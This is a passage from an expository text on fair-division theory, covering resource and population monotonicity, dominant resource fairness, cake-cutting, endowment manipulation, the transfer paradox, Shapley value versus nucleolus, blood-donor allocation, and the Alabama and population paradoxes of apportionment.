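Under the egalitarian rule, a claimant's bid on a good she never receives can change the allocation. Suppose two claimants bid (6, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 6) for a, b and c. Claimant 1 gets a and half of b, claimant 2 gets c and the other half, and each has a utility of 7.5. If claimant 1 raises her bid on c to 3, she still gets none of it. But her bids now add up to more, so her bundle is a smaller fraction of that total, and the rule raises her share of b to 8/11 to compensate. Her true utility rises to 8.18 and claimant 2's falls to 6.82. Under the competitive rule, changing a losing bid has no effect as long as it still loses.

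That seems a strong argument for the competitive rule, although Moulin notes that it is not strategyproof for linear utilities either. The egalitarian rule treats flexible claimants better. Suppose three claimants each want a different good and a fourth is happy with any of the three goods. The competitive rule gives each of the first three 3/4 of the good they want and the fourth 1/4 of each good, which is no better for her than equal division. The egalitarian rule gives her half of each good.

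### Growth that must hurt someone

The results differ when goods are complements. Suppose two users share a cluster with 12 processors and 12 units of memory. Each job of user 1 needs 2 processors and 1 unit of memory, and each job of user 2 needs 1 processor and 2 units of memory. A user's utility is the number of jobs she can run, including fractions, so users have Leontief utilities over private goods. With half the cluster each, both could run 3 jobs, but a better division lets both run 4.

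Now suppose a rule is efficient and gives each user at least the number of jobs she could run with half of everything.

1. If the cluster gets 12 more processors, half of everything is 12 processors and 6 units of memory. User 1 could run 6 jobs with that and user 2 could run 3. These 9 jobs use all the memory, so the rule has to return exactly 6 and 3.
2. If the original cluster gets 12 more units of memory instead, the rule has to return 3 and 6 for the same reason.
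3. By resource monotonicity, user 2 must not lose when the processors arrive, so she can run at most 3 jobs on the original cluster. User 1 must not lose when the memory arrives, so she can run at most 3 as well. But 3 jobs each is inefficient, because 4 each is possible.

This is a case of Moulin and Thomson's theorem that, when the amounts to be divided may vary, no rule is efficient, resource monotonic and at least as good for everyone as equal division. They also proved that an efficient and resource monotonic rule must sometimes give one claimant more of every good than another.

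Both results require a range of preferences that includes strong complements. Bogomolnaia and Moulin point out that the competitive rule satisfies all three conditions for linear utilities, so some complementarity is necessary. Thomson reports that the competitive rule is also resource monotonic and population monotonic if demand for every good rises with income and a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another. For example, under Cobb-Douglas utility, if each claimant's values add up to 1, the competitive rule divides each good in proportion to the claimants' values for it. Extra supply is then shared in the same proportions, and a newcomer reduces everyone's fraction.

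We can also avoid the conflict by comparing users against a fixed reference, whatever the real cluster contains. Suppose a rule compares them by how many jobs each could run on a cluster of 12 processors and 12 units of memory. Both could run 6, so the rule always gives them equal numbers of jobs. They run 4 each before and after the new processors arrive, and nobody loses. Thomson regards resource monotonicity as a very strong point in favour of such rules. Moulin sets them aside because they fail basic fairness tests and the choice of reference is arbitrary. Moulin's objection seems stronger for a cluster that its users own equally, since user 1 could run 6 jobs with half of the larger cluster and could reasonably ask for that half instead.

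Population monotonicity is easier to combine with the guarantee of equal division, because the egalitarian rule satisfies both and is efficient. But it conflicts with freedom from envy, which requires that nobody prefer another claimant's bundle to her own. Thomson reports Kim's 2004 result that no efficient and envy-free rule is population monotonic, even if all preferences are convex, strictly increasing and unaffected by scale. The proof requires at least eight people.

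For chores, resource monotonicity requires that extra work make nobody better off. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) proves that, even with linear utilities, when there are at least three people and two chores, no efficient rule both satisfies this condition and leaves everybody at least as well off as equal division.

### Cakes and rooms

The conflict can also return for goods that are perfect substitutes if each person must receive one connected piece. Mathematicians study this as cake-cutting, where the cake stands for land, broadcasting time or anything else whose parts people value differently. Suppose a strip of land consists of plots A and B. One person cuts it into two pieces that she values equally, and the other chooses one. If the cutter values the plots equally and the chooser wants only A, the cut falls between them and the chooser gets all of A. Suppose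 the strip then gains a plot C next to A, so that the order is C, A, B. The cutter values C as much as each of the other plots, and the chooser does not want it. The cutter now cuts through the middle of A, and the chooser gets only half of it.

*Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) finds that every method based on cutting and choosing violates both axioms. If each person must receive a connected piece, no efficient rule that gives each of n people at least 1/n of the cake by her own valuation can satisfy either axiom. If pieces need not be connected, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015) prove in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* that maximising the product of utilities is efficient, envy-free, and both resource and population monotonic.

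Alkan studies a case in between, in which each person gets at most one indivisible object plus some money, as when housemates divide rooms and rent. Suppose all the objects are desirable, and people start from the efficient and envy-free division that makes the largest sum of money attached to any object as small as possible. When a new object appears, there is always a new efficient and envy-free division in which nobody is worse off. If there are at least as many people as objects, this is the only starting point that works for every possible new object. It also works when a person leaves, because some new division then moves everybody else's welfare in the same direction. The others all gain if that largest sum was positive and all lose if it was negative, as when every housemate pays rent, because fewer people then have to cover it. This starting point may not work when an object is lost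 or a person is added, so for those changes Alkan's theorem starts from the division that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

### The same complements, public and private

For users of a cluster, Ali Ghodsi and co-authors proposed dominant resource fairness in 2011. A user's dominant resource is the one of which she uses the largest fraction, and the rule gives all users the same fraction of their dominant resources. This is the egalitarian rule for Leontief utility without any waste. If J_i is the number of jobs user i could run alone on the whole cluster, every user gets the same fraction λ of her J_i, and

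λ = min over resources a of (supply of a) / Σ_i J_i · (amount of a that each job of i needs).

The rule is population monotonic because a newcomer adds a term to each sum in this formula and changes nothing else, so λ cannot rise. Each of n users is also at least as well off as under equal division, because every sum is at most n times the supply, which makes λ at least 1/n.

The rule is not resource monotonic. On the cluster with 12 processors and 12 units of memory, both users could run 6 jobs alone, and λ is 2/3, so each runs 4. With 24 processors, user 1 could run 12 jobs alone and user 2 still only 6. Now λ is 1/2, so they run 6 and 3. User 2 has lost a job because the cluster has more processors. (Moulin's survey lists resource monotonicity among the rule's properties and the equal-division guarantee as the missing one, but the survey's own formula gives the reverse. Bogomolnaia and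 Moulin also write that the rule is not resource monotonic.)

The competitive rule does worse because it satisfies neither axiom under Leontief utility. Suppose the cluster again has 12 units of each resource. Each of Ann's jobs needs one processor, each of Bob's needs one processor and one unit of memory, and each of Carla's needs one unit of memory. Carla joins after the other two.

| | Ann | Bob | Carla |
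|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive rule, before Carla joins | 6 | 6 | – |
| Competitive rule, after | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Dominant resource fairness, before | 6 | 6 | – |
| Dominant resource fairness, after | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Before Carla joins, memory is plentiful, so it is free under the competitive rule. Once she joins, memory has a price, which makes Bob's jobs more expensive. He runs fewer of them, which frees processors for Ann, so Ann gains from Carla's arrival.

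The earlier example of three donors who give $1 each has the same structure, with donor 2, who supports both a and b, in Bob's place. When donor 3 joins, the EDR, which also maximises a product of Leontief utilities, raises both projects from $1 to $1.50. Donor 1 gains, as Ann does, but nobody loses, because donor 3 brings a dollar to b and donor 2 benefits from it. Bob loses because Carla brings no memory and he cannot use the memory she takes.

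A donation pool holds only money, which the organisers can put into any project, whereas a cluster has fixed amounts of several resources, and processors cannot replace memory. If all the resources grow by 10%, dominant resource fairness gives everybody 10% more jobs. Resource monotonicity can fail when only one resource grows, because that changes which users need scarce resources. If the users instead shared a budget and could buy processors and memory at fixed outside prices, they could divide the money equally, which would be efficient and satisfy both axioms.

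### When more is not always better

Suppose two workers have to divide a fixed number of hours of work, and each has an ideal number. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a worker is worse off the further she gets from her ideal in either direction. Because extra hours may help or hurt a worker, Thomson (2014), in *Fully allocating a commodity among agents with single-peaked preferences*, restates both axioms. They now require that if the amount to divide changes, or people join or leave, everyone present before and after is affected in the same direction.

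The best-known rule here is the uniform rule. If the ideals add up to more than the available amount, each person gets the smaller of her ideal and a common ceiling. If they add up to less, each person gets the larger of her ideal and a common floor. Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that it is the only efficient and strategyproof rule that does not depend on people's names.

Even the uniform rule violates both restated axioms. Suppose worker 1's ideal is 2 hours and worker 2's is 8.

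| Case | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours to divide | 2 | 4 | – |
| 14 hours to divide | 6 | 8 | – |
| 14 hours, and a third worker with an ideal of 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

When the work grows from 6 to 14 hours, worker 2 reaches her ideal but worker 1 has to work three times as long as she wants. When the third worker arrives, worker 1 returns to her ideal but worker 2 works less than she wants. Thomson reports that no envy-free rule satisfies either axiom, and neither does any rule that leaves everybody at least as well off as equal division, whether or not it is efficient.

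In both comparisons, a shortage of work turns into a surplus or the reverse. If we require solidarity only when this does not happen, the uniform rule satisfies both axioms. Extra hours raise the ceiling during a shortage, which brings people closer to their ideals, and raise the floor during a surplus, which pushes people further away. Thomson also proves that the uniform rule is the only efficient and envy-free rule that satisfies this weaker form of resource monotonicity, provided that everyone has some finite amount she likes no better than nothing. The same is true for the weaker form of population monotonicity among rules that give the same result when we duplicate the whole problem.

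### Goods that people either want or don't

With indivisible goods, maximizing the product of utilities is no longer resource monotonic, even when values are additive. Suppose two heirs value items a, b and c at (5, 4, 0) and (10, 2, 9). If there are only a and b, the largest product comes from giving b to heir 1 and a to heir 2, which is 4 × 10 = 40. When c is added, the largest product comes from giving a and b to heir 1 and c to heir 2, which is 9 × 9 = 81. Heir 2's utility falls from 10 to 9, although she wanted the new item and received it. Kratz (2014) proves in *Overlapping Multiple Assignments* that no efficient rule is resource monotonic if preferences over bundles can be arbitrary.

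The problem does not arise if each claimant either wants a good or does not, so that her utility is the number of wanted goods she gets. Maximising the product of utilities then coincides with the leximin rule and, with suitable tie-breaking, is strategyproof and resource monotonic, according to *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Brandl, Suksompong and Teh, 2026). Moulin reports that for divisible goods the competitive rule is also population monotonic and group-strategyproof in this case.

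By contrast, with approval ballots over public projects, no efficient and strategyproof rule gives every voter something. A voter can leave a popular project off her ballot and still enjoy it, because others will fund it. With private goods, she gains nothing by hiding what she wants, because she doesn't benefit from other people's bundles.

Fairness and efficiency alone do not single out this rule. Suppose claimant 1 wants goods 1 to 4 and claimant 2 wants goods 3 to 8. The product is largest when each gets four goods, but giving two to claimant 1 and six to claimant 2 is also efficient and envy-free. Brandl, Suksompong and Teh prove that, for any number of claimants, a rule that satisfies five conditions must maximise the product.

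- Nobody envies another claimant's bundle once we remove some one good from it.
- The rule is strategyproof.
- Relabelling the goods does not change anyone's utility.
- The rule hands out every good that somebody wants, and no others.
- If a claimant stops wanting a good she was not getting, the allocation stays the same.

The last condition is similar to the one about losing bids. It also implies that nobody can obtain a good by ceasing to want it.

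In the example, the proof starts by supposing that a rule gives claimant 1 only goods 1 and 2. By the last condition, she would still get them if she also wanted good 3 but not good 4. Now let her want more of claimant 2's goods, one at a time. If this got her a good she already wanted, she could have gained by lying earlier. If it got her the newly wanted good, she could drop from her list another good that she did not get, and the allocation would stay the same. Her list would then match an earlier one with the goods relabelled, but she would have three goods instead of two. So she still gets only two goods. Once she wants four of claimant 2's six goods, she prefers claimant 2's bundle to her own even after we remove any one good from it, which violates the first condition.

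For two claimants, they also prove a version that uses resource monotonicity in place of the last condition and requires that nobody receive a good she does not want. Resource monotonicity matters less to this result than the other conditions. If we drop any one of the others, some rule that does not maximise the product satisfies the rest. By contrast, they show only that dropping resource monotonicity allows a rule to break ties inconsistently, favouring one claimant in some problems and the other claimant in different problems with the same number of wanted goods.

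## Can an owner or partner end up with less by bringing more?

Yes, an owner or partner can end up with less by bringing more. Heirs and cluster users own their supply in common, but traders and business partners each bring something of their own, which affects what they receive. At market prices, a trader can be better off after destroying half of her goods. In a partnership, a member who makes the others more productive can lose income if the rule for dividing income must also keep partners from leaving.

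### Throwing away half the apples

Aumann and Peleg (1974), in *A note on Gale's example*, describe a market with two traders. Suppose Alice owns 20 apples, Bob owns 10 packs of butter, and both have the same tastes. They trade at competitive equilibrium prices, and Alice ends up with 4 apples and 2 packs of butter. If she throws away 10 apples before trading, she ends up with 5 of each.

One utility function that gives these numbers is u = 1/√(1/a² + 1/b²), where a is the number of apples and b is the number of packs of butter. If Alice brings A apples to the market, an apple costs (10/A)³ packs of butter, and she takes home the fraction 100/(100 + A²) of all the apples and butter.

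| Apples Alice brings | Price of an apple, in butter | Her income, in butter | Alice's apples and butter | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 4, 2 | 1.79 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 4.4 | 4.6, 3.1 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5, 5 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 4, 8 | 3.58 |

Bob needs apples to go with his butter, and he can buy them only from Alice. When she halves the supply, the price rises eightfold, so her income in butter quadruples. Bob's share falls from 16 apples and 8 packs of butter to 5 of each. Alice does best by keeping about 7 apples.

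The gain depends on how poorly butter substitutes for apples. If both traders had Cobb-Douglas utility with equal weights on the two goods, halving the supply of apples would double their price, so Alice's income in butter would stay the same. She would always get half of everything, and destroying apples would just leave her with fewer apples. The gain also depends on her being the only seller. Lahiri (2008), in *Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments*, notes that every trader in a finite market has a little of this power, but that the effect is normally very small.

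### Gifts that make the giver richer

An owner can also gain by giving goods away, while the recipient loses. This is called the transfer paradox. The question goes back to a 1929 debate between John Maynard Keynes and Bertil Ohlin about the effects of German reparations, and Wassily Leontief gave the first rigorous example in 1936.

Kang and Rasmusen (2016) work through a three-country version in *The Transfer Paradox*. Each country eats apples and butter in a fixed ratio (Leontief utility), so we can measure its utility by the butter it eats. The giver sends 20 apples to the receiver.

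| | Giver | Receiver | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns | 100 apples | 100 butter | 100 apples |
| Apples it wants per unit of butter | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Utility before the gift | 33⅓ | 50 | 16⅔ |
| Utility after the gift | 40 | 40 | 20 |

At the initial price of 2 apples per unit of butter, the gift cuts the giver's demand for butter by 6⅔ units but raises the receiver's by only 5, because the receiver spends a larger share of extra income on apples than the giver does. Some butter is left unsold, so its price falls. The receiver's income comes from selling butter, so the lower price makes it poorer and it buys less. The third country can now buy more butter, but it needs four apples with each unit, so it keeps more of its own apples and makes apples scarcer still. The market clears only when the price of butter has fallen to 1 apple. By then the receiver has lost more from the lower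 price than it gained from the gift.

With a gift of t apples in the same model, the price of butter is (200 − 4t)/(100 + t). The giver's utility is (100 + t)/3, the receiver's is (100 − t)/2 and the third country's is (100 + t)/6. So each apple given away makes the giver better off and the receiver worse off, until the gift reaches 50 apples and the price of butter falls to zero.

With only two countries, a gift from one to the other cannot leave the recipient worse off at a stable equilibrium, meaning one to which prices return after a small disturbance. Paul Samuelson conjectured this, and Balasko (2014), in *The transfer problem*, shows that with any number of goods, a gift harms the recipient exactly when the equilibrium has an index of −1. Apart from exceptional cases, each equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices in a market add up to +1. A gift therefore cannot harm the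 recipient in a two-party market with a single equilibrium.

Kang and Rasmusen also give a two-country example with three equilibria, in which one country gives away 1% of its apples. The giver's utility falls at the two stable equilibria, from 70.0 to 68.6 and from 147.0 to 143.6. At the unstable one it rises from 132.3 to 136.5, but a market is unlikely to stay there. A gift could also help the giver by changing which stable equilibrium the traders expect, although an announcement might work as well.

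David Gale showed in 1974 that the paradox can occur at a stable equilibrium when there is a third party. In his example, the giver and the receiver both gain, and the third party loses. This version seems more likely in practice, because a receiver that foresees a loss can refuse the gift. In Kang and Rasmusen's example, the giver's utility rises from 80 to 106⅔ and the receiver's from 20 to 26⅔, while the third country's falls from 100 to 66⅔.

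Destroying goods is often more profitable than giving them away. In the example in the table, the giver could also bring the price of butter down to 1 apple by destroying 6⅔ apples instead of giving away 20. Its utility would then be 46⅔ instead of 40, because it would keep more apples to sell at that price.

### Hiding is harder to prevent than destroying

These examples concern one rule, trade at equilibrium prices, so another rule might do better. Andrew Postlewaite examined this possibility in 1979 for rules that are efficient and leave every trader at least as well off as she would be keeping her own goods. His answer depends on what happens to the goods a trader doesn't bring.

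- If she destroys them, some rules of this kind ensure that she never gains.
- If she hides them and consumes them afterwards, no rule of this kind can ensure this.

One rule gives every trader the utility she would get from her own goods plus k apples and k packs of butter, where k is the largest number for which there is enough to do this for everyone. Under this rule, Alice may change k by destroying some of her apples, but she cannot gain by it.

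1. If k′ is no larger than k, Alice is worse off, because her own goods have shrunk and the addition has not grown.
2. If k′ is larger than k, Bob is better off. Alice must then be worse off, because otherwise the traders could have reached the new outcome with the original goods, and the original outcome would not have been efficient.

This argument doesn't apply to hiding, because the rule doesn't allocate the hidden apples and Alice adds them to whatever it gives her. The table shows her utility in the original example, where k is about 4.6 if she reports everything.

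| Alice's choice | Equilibrium prices | The rule with equal additions |
|---|---|---|
| Brings all 20 apples | 1.79 | 4.54 |
| Destroys 10 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| Hides 10 and eats them later | 4.74 | 4.74 |

Lahiri describes a simpler rule with the same weakness, in which one trader takes all the gains from trade and the others end up as well off as if they had not traded. Suppose a seller owns two units that are worth $1 and $0.50 to her. If she shows both, she receives $1.50. If she shows only one, she receives $1 for it and keeps the other, which is now worth $1 to her, for a total of $2.

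Later results strengthen the impossibility for hiding. Yi (1991), in *Manipulation via Withholding*, proves that it holds for every efficient rule, including rules that leave some traders worse off than if they hadn't traded. It also holds when a trader recovers only part of what she hides, so even hiding with heavy losses differs from destroying, where she recovers nothing. In *Borrowing-proofness*, Thomson shows that traders can also gain by overstating what they own. Under every efficient rule that leaves nobody worse off than if she hadn't traded, some trader can gain by borrowing goods to trade with and returning them afterwards.

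When objects are indivisible, an efficient rule can also reward traders for destroying some of what they own. Efficient rules that prevent this exist for two traders with simple enough preferences over bundles, but not in general. Coreno (2024) finds that if traders rank bundles lexicographically, no rule that always selects a core allocation prevents them from hiding objects. A similar problem arises when universities offer scholarships to attract students. *Manilulation via endowments in university-admission problem* (Iris and Ozkal-Sanver, 2011) shows that under many scholarship rules, every rule that produces stable matches lets some university gain by destroying part of its funds.

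### Why donors to a pool do not hold back

Under the EDR, no Leontief donor can gain by contributing less. Yet the EDR's distribution is a Lindahl equilibrium, and *Borrowing-proofness of the Lindahl rule in Kolm triangle economies* (Thomson, 2010) shows that people can gain under the Lindahl rule by hiding money.

The models differ in what money is worth outside the pool. In Thomson's model, people can spend their money on themselves or on a public project. Suppose two people have $100 each, and each person's utility is her private spending multiplied by the amount spent on the project. Under the Lindahl rule, each puts half of her reported money into the project. If both report $100, the project gets $100, each keeps $50, and each has a utility of 50 × 100 = 5,000. If one reports only $50, she pays $25 and keeps $75, the project gets $75, and her utility is 75 × 75 = 5,625.

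In the donation model, donors have already set the money aside, so a dollar they hide is worth nothing to them. That assumption is reasonable for people deciding how to divide a charity budget but not for people deciding how large it should be. Destroying money would not help in Thomson's model either, because it would reduce both the project and the person's private spending. Overstating one's money would not help, because Thomson proves that nobody gains by borrowing under the Lindahl rule when people's preferences do not depend on the scale of their spending, as is the case here.

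### Paying partners for what they add

Partners who produce something together have no market price to set their shares, so they need a rule for dividing what they earn. Cooperative game theory describes such a partnership by giving every coalition S of players a number v(S), called the worth of S, which is what S could earn on its own. A rule divides v(N), the worth of the whole group. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition she isn't in is the amount its worth would rise if she joined.

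Three monotonicity axioms apply, each stronger than the one before.

- *Aggregate monotonicity*: if the whole group's worth rises and nothing else changes, no player gets less.
- *Coalitional monotonicity*: if one coalition's worth rises and nothing else changes, no member of that coalition gets less.
- *Strong monotonicity*: if none of a player's marginal contributions fall from one game to another, she does not get less in the second game.

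H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the only rule that is strongly monotonic, divides all of v(N) and gives interchangeable players equal shares. The Shapley value gives each player her marginal contribution to those who arrive before her, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

Suppose player 1 owns a workshop. Player 2 can earn $60 a day in it and player 3 can earn $30, but nobody earns anything without it.

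| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **45** | **30** | **15** |

If player 3 takes a course and can now earn $60 a day, the averages become $60, $30 and $30. Player 3's pay doubles, player 1 gains because the workshop adds more, and player 2 still gets $30 because her marginal contributions have not changed. Splitting the total equally would satisfy the two weaker axioms but not the strong one. It would raise player 2's pay from $30 to $40 even though she contributes no more than before, and cut it back to $30 if player 3 lost the skill.

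Young's theorem has a short proof. Strong monotonicity, applied in both directions, means that a player's pay depends only on her marginal contributions. Every game is a sum of blocks, each of which pays a fixed positive or negative amount to any coalition that contains a particular group. The workshop has two blocks, $60 for {1, 2} and $30 for {1, 3}. We can then determine the payments by induction on the number of blocks.

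1. With no blocks, every coalition earns nothing. Since all players are interchangeable, each gets zero.
2. If a player is missing from some block, removing that block does not affect her marginal contributions. Her pay is therefore the same as in a game with fewer blocks, where we already know it.
3. Players who belong to every block are interchangeable, so they split what is left equally.

In the workshop, player 2 is not in the $30 block. Without that block, players 1 and 2 would split $60 equally, so she gets $30. By the same reasoning, player 3 gets $15, and player 1 gets the remaining $45. Each step leaves only one possible payment, and the Shapley value meets all the conditions, so it is the only rule that does.

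### When a stable rule punishes improvement

The Shapley value does not account for the possibility that partners will leave. A division is in the core if every coalition gets at least its worth, so that none gains by leaving. The Shapley value is in the core in the workshop example, and whenever a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one within it, but not in general.

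Suppose players 1 and 2 are cooks and players 3 and 4 own kitchens. One cook in one kitchen earns $100 a day. The four together earn $200, and in any core division each cook-owner pair gets exactly $100. So each cook gets the same amount t, and each owner gets 100 − t.

Now suppose player 3 enlarges her kitchen so that both cooks can work there. The coalition {1, 2, 3} can earn $200 instead of $100, and nothing else changes.

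- Players 1, 2 and 3 can earn the full $200 without player 4, so player 4 gets nothing.
- Either cook could go to player 4 and keep the whole $100 they would earn there, so each cook must get $100.
- Player 3 therefore gets nothing.

If instead player 1 learns to run two kitchens at once, {1, 3, 4} can earn $200, and the same reasoning leaves both cooks with nothing. Under coalitional monotonicity, player 3 must not lose by enlarging her kitchen, so her original pay, 100 − t, must have been zero. Player 1 must not lose by learning, so t must also have been zero, which is impossible because the two payments add up to 100.

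With four or more players, no rule that always chooses from the core when it can is coalitionally monotonic. Young proved this for five or more players in 1985, and David Housman and Lori Clark extended the result to four in 1998. With three players, some rules meet both conditions.

The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler proposed in 1969, always lies in the core when the core is not empty. A coalition's margin is the amount by which its members' total payoff exceeds its worth. The nucleolus is the allocation that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

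| Rule | Before | After player 3 enlarges the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 100, 100, 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 58.33, 58.33, 58.33, 25 |

Under the Shapley value, player 3 gains, but player 4 and a cook together now get $83.33 and could earn $100 by leaving. Under the nucleolus, nobody has a reason to leave, but player 3 would never have enlarged the kitchen. If partners cannot leave, as when departments of one firm share its costs, the Shapley value seems the better choice. If they can leave easily, a rule that rewards improvement may cause the partnership to break up.

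Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1974, with a nine-player game, that the nucleolus can fail even aggregate monotonicity. Four players are enough to show this. Suppose player 2 can earn $5 alone, players 3 and 4 can earn $20 together, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} can each earn $30, and {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4} can each earn $25. Any other coalition of fewer than four players earns $5 if it contains player 2 and nothing otherwise. When all four together earn $40, the nucleolus pays each of them $10. When they earn $46, it pays players 1 to 4 $9, $13, $12 and $12, so player 1 gets $1 less because the group earned $6 more.

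The tightest coalitions are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 4}. Raising their margins equally, from $0 to $4, requires $12 each for players 3 and 4 and leaves $22 for players 1 and 2 together. The next tightest are player 2 alone and {1, 3, 4}. Players 3 and 4 have already gained $4 between them, which counts towards the margin of {1, 3, 4}, so the rule moves money from player 1 to player 2 until the two margins are equal. Dividing each margin by the size of the coalition gives a variant that is aggregate monotonic, but this variant also stays in the core, so it too would leave player 3 with nothing for enlarging the kitchen.

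For public projects with Leontief utility, this conflict does not arise, since the EDR is both contribution-monotonic and always in the core.

### Patients who bring blood donors

In many countries, a patient who needs blood must find relatives or friends to donate. According to *Blood Allocation with Replacement Donors* (Han, Kesten and Ünver, 2021), volunteers supply less than half of the blood in 56 countries, and blood banks in India, China and Brazil use replacement donor programmes, officially or unofficially. These programmes usually require a fixed number of donated units for each unit a patient receives. Some patients cannot find enough donors, so staff bend the rules for them or the patients pay strangers to pose as friends.

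In the paper's model, each patient has a maximum need, a guaranteed minimum (possibly zero), and a set of donors who can each give one unit. The blood bank also has a stock from volunteers. A patient's schedule is the number of units she receives and the number her donors give. She prefers more blood to less and, for the same amount of blood, fewer donors. The bank sets a menu of schedules for each patient, which may depend on the donors she brings. It then chooses the combination of schedules it ranks highest, subject to blood types and supply.

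Han and colleagues prove that if the menus meet three conditions, such a mechanism is *donor monotonic*, meaning that a patient who brings more donors never receives less blood.

1. Each menu satisfies a form of convexity for whole numbers, which limits gaps between the schedules it offers.
2. If a patient receives one more unit, the bank can also ask one more of her donors to give, if it needs to.
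3. The menu becomes more favourable to the patient as she brings more donors.

The third condition rules out a well-meant exemption for patients without donors. Suppose a bank gives these patients two units each, but gives everyone else only one unit for each unit donated on their behalf. A patient who needs two units and brings one donor would get only one unit, so she would do better to come alone. A bank can still favour patients who struggle to find donors, as long as nobody gets a worse menu for bringing another donor.

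With suitable rankings, these mechanisms are also efficient for the patients, whereas in the market for apples and butter every efficient rule can let an owner gain by hiding goods. Compatible units of blood are interchangeable here, so a patient cares only about how many she gets, and a donor she does not bring gives her no blood. Under a stronger version of the third condition, the mechanisms satisfy a stronger form of incentive compatibility.

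The paper also simulates the effects with India's distribution of blood types. One mechanism of this kind, with flexible rates of exchange, produced 19–28% more transfusions than the same mechanism with a one-for-one rate. The one-for-one version produced 3–164% more than a simulated version of current practice. The simulations assume that patients bring donors as the model predicts. The monotonicity theorem covers only the patient who brings the extra donor, so it does not rule out other patients receiving less than before.

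Singapore, Israel, Chile and China apply a looser version of the same idea to organ donation by giving registered donors priority if they need a transplant themselves. *Optimal organ allocation policy under blood-type barriers with the donor-priority rule* (Kim and Li, 2022) finds that this reward can differ by blood type. Patients of any blood type can receive type O organs, so if hospitals give some of them to type A patients, registered type O donors have a worse chance of a transplant than registered type A donors. Fewer type O people then register. More type A people register, but not enough to make up for the lost type O donors, because the transferred organs are spread over a larger group of registered donors. Under fairly general assumptions about what registering costs people, the total number of donors is highest when hospitals reserve each type's organs for patients of the same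 type.

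## What goes wrong when the units cannot be split, as with seats in a parliament?

When a parliament grows, a state can lose a seat. A state with a growing population can also lose a seat to one with a shrinking population. Neither could happen if seats were as divisible as money. Suppose state i has p_i residents, all the states together have P, and the parliament (the "house") has h seats. State i's exact share, which the literature calls its quota, is

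q_i = h · p_i / P.

After the 2020 census, New York's exact share by population was 26.56 of the 435 seats in the US House of Representatives, but a state can only have a whole number of seats. If states could receive exact shares, a larger house would give every state more, and extra residents would increase their own state's share and reduce the others'. A state's population corresponds to a project's valuation in a donation pool, and the size of the house corresponds to the total contributed. The same formula divides seats among parties according to their votes.

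### A larger house, a smaller delegation

Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, proposed a simple way to round. Each state first gets the whole-number part of its exact share. The remaining seats then go, one each, to the states with the largest leftover fractions.

Young (2004), in *Fairness in Apportionment*, gives an example with three states, A, B and C, which have 7.27, 1.23 and 2.22 million residents.

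| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share of 21 seats | 14.24 | 2.41 | 4.35 |
| Hamilton's method | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Exact share of 22 seats | 14.92 | 2.52 | 4.56 |
| Hamilton's method | 15 | 2 | 5 |

With 21 seats, one seat remains after the first step, and B gets it because its fraction, 0.41, is the largest. With 22 seats, two remain, and they go to A and C, which now have the largest fractions, so B loses a seat even though its exact share has gone up.

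All three exact shares rise by the same percentage, but A's rises by 0.68 of a seat and B's by only 0.11. Under Hamilton's method, a seat can pass from state i to state j only if i's exact share has risen by no more than j's, measured in seats. A state's surplus is its seats minus its exact share. Two states' surpluses never differ by more than 1, because if one state gets an extra seat and another does not, the first state's exact share has at least as large a fractional part. So i's surplus minus j's can fall by at most 2, from 1 to −1. If i loses a seat and j gains one, the difference falls by 2 from that alone, and it would fall further if i's exact share had risen by more than j's.

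### Alabama, Virginia and Oklahoma

Hamilton's method became US law in 1850. After the 1880 census, C. W. Seaton, chief clerk of the Census Office, calculated each state's seats for every House size from 275 to 350. Alabama would have received 8 seats in a House of 299 but only 7 in a House of 300, and this became known as the Alabama paradox. After the 1900 census, Maine's calculated allocation switched between 3 and 4 seats five times as the House size rose from 350 to 400. Congress effectively abandoned the method and enlarged the House to 386 seats, a size at which no state lost a seat.

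In the population paradox, a state loses a seat to another state that is growing more slowly. *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022) gives the example of Virginia and Maine, which had 1,854,184 and 694,466 residents in 1900. Over the next year Virginia grew by 19,767, or 1.07%, and Maine by 4,649, or 0.67%. A new apportionment by Hamilton's method would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine. Both states' exact shares of the seats had fallen. Virginia's fell by a smaller percentage, but because its share was much larger, it lost a larger fraction of a seat.

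Young gives a still clearer case. From 1960 to 1961 North Dakota lost residents while Pennsylvania gained them, though more slowly than the country as a whole. North Dakota's exact share of seats fell from 1.541 to 1.519 and Pennsylvania's from 27.576 to 27.350. Hamilton's method would have given the extra seat to Pennsylvania in 1960 but to North Dakota in 1961.

The third paradox appeared when Oklahoma became a state in 1907. Congress added five seats for it, about its fair share, so that the other states could keep theirs. But when officials recalculated the whole house by Hamilton's method, New York lost a seat and Maine gained one, as *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) recounts. The same thing can happen in the three-state example. Suppose a fourth state, D, joins with 2.32 million residents. At the old ratio of residents to seats, its exact share is 4.54, so the house grows from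 21 seats to 26. The exact shares of A, B, C and D are now 14.50, 2.45, 4.43 and 4.63. Rounding these down leaves two seats, which go to D and A, so B loses its third seat to A because D has joined.

### Another meaning of population monotonicity

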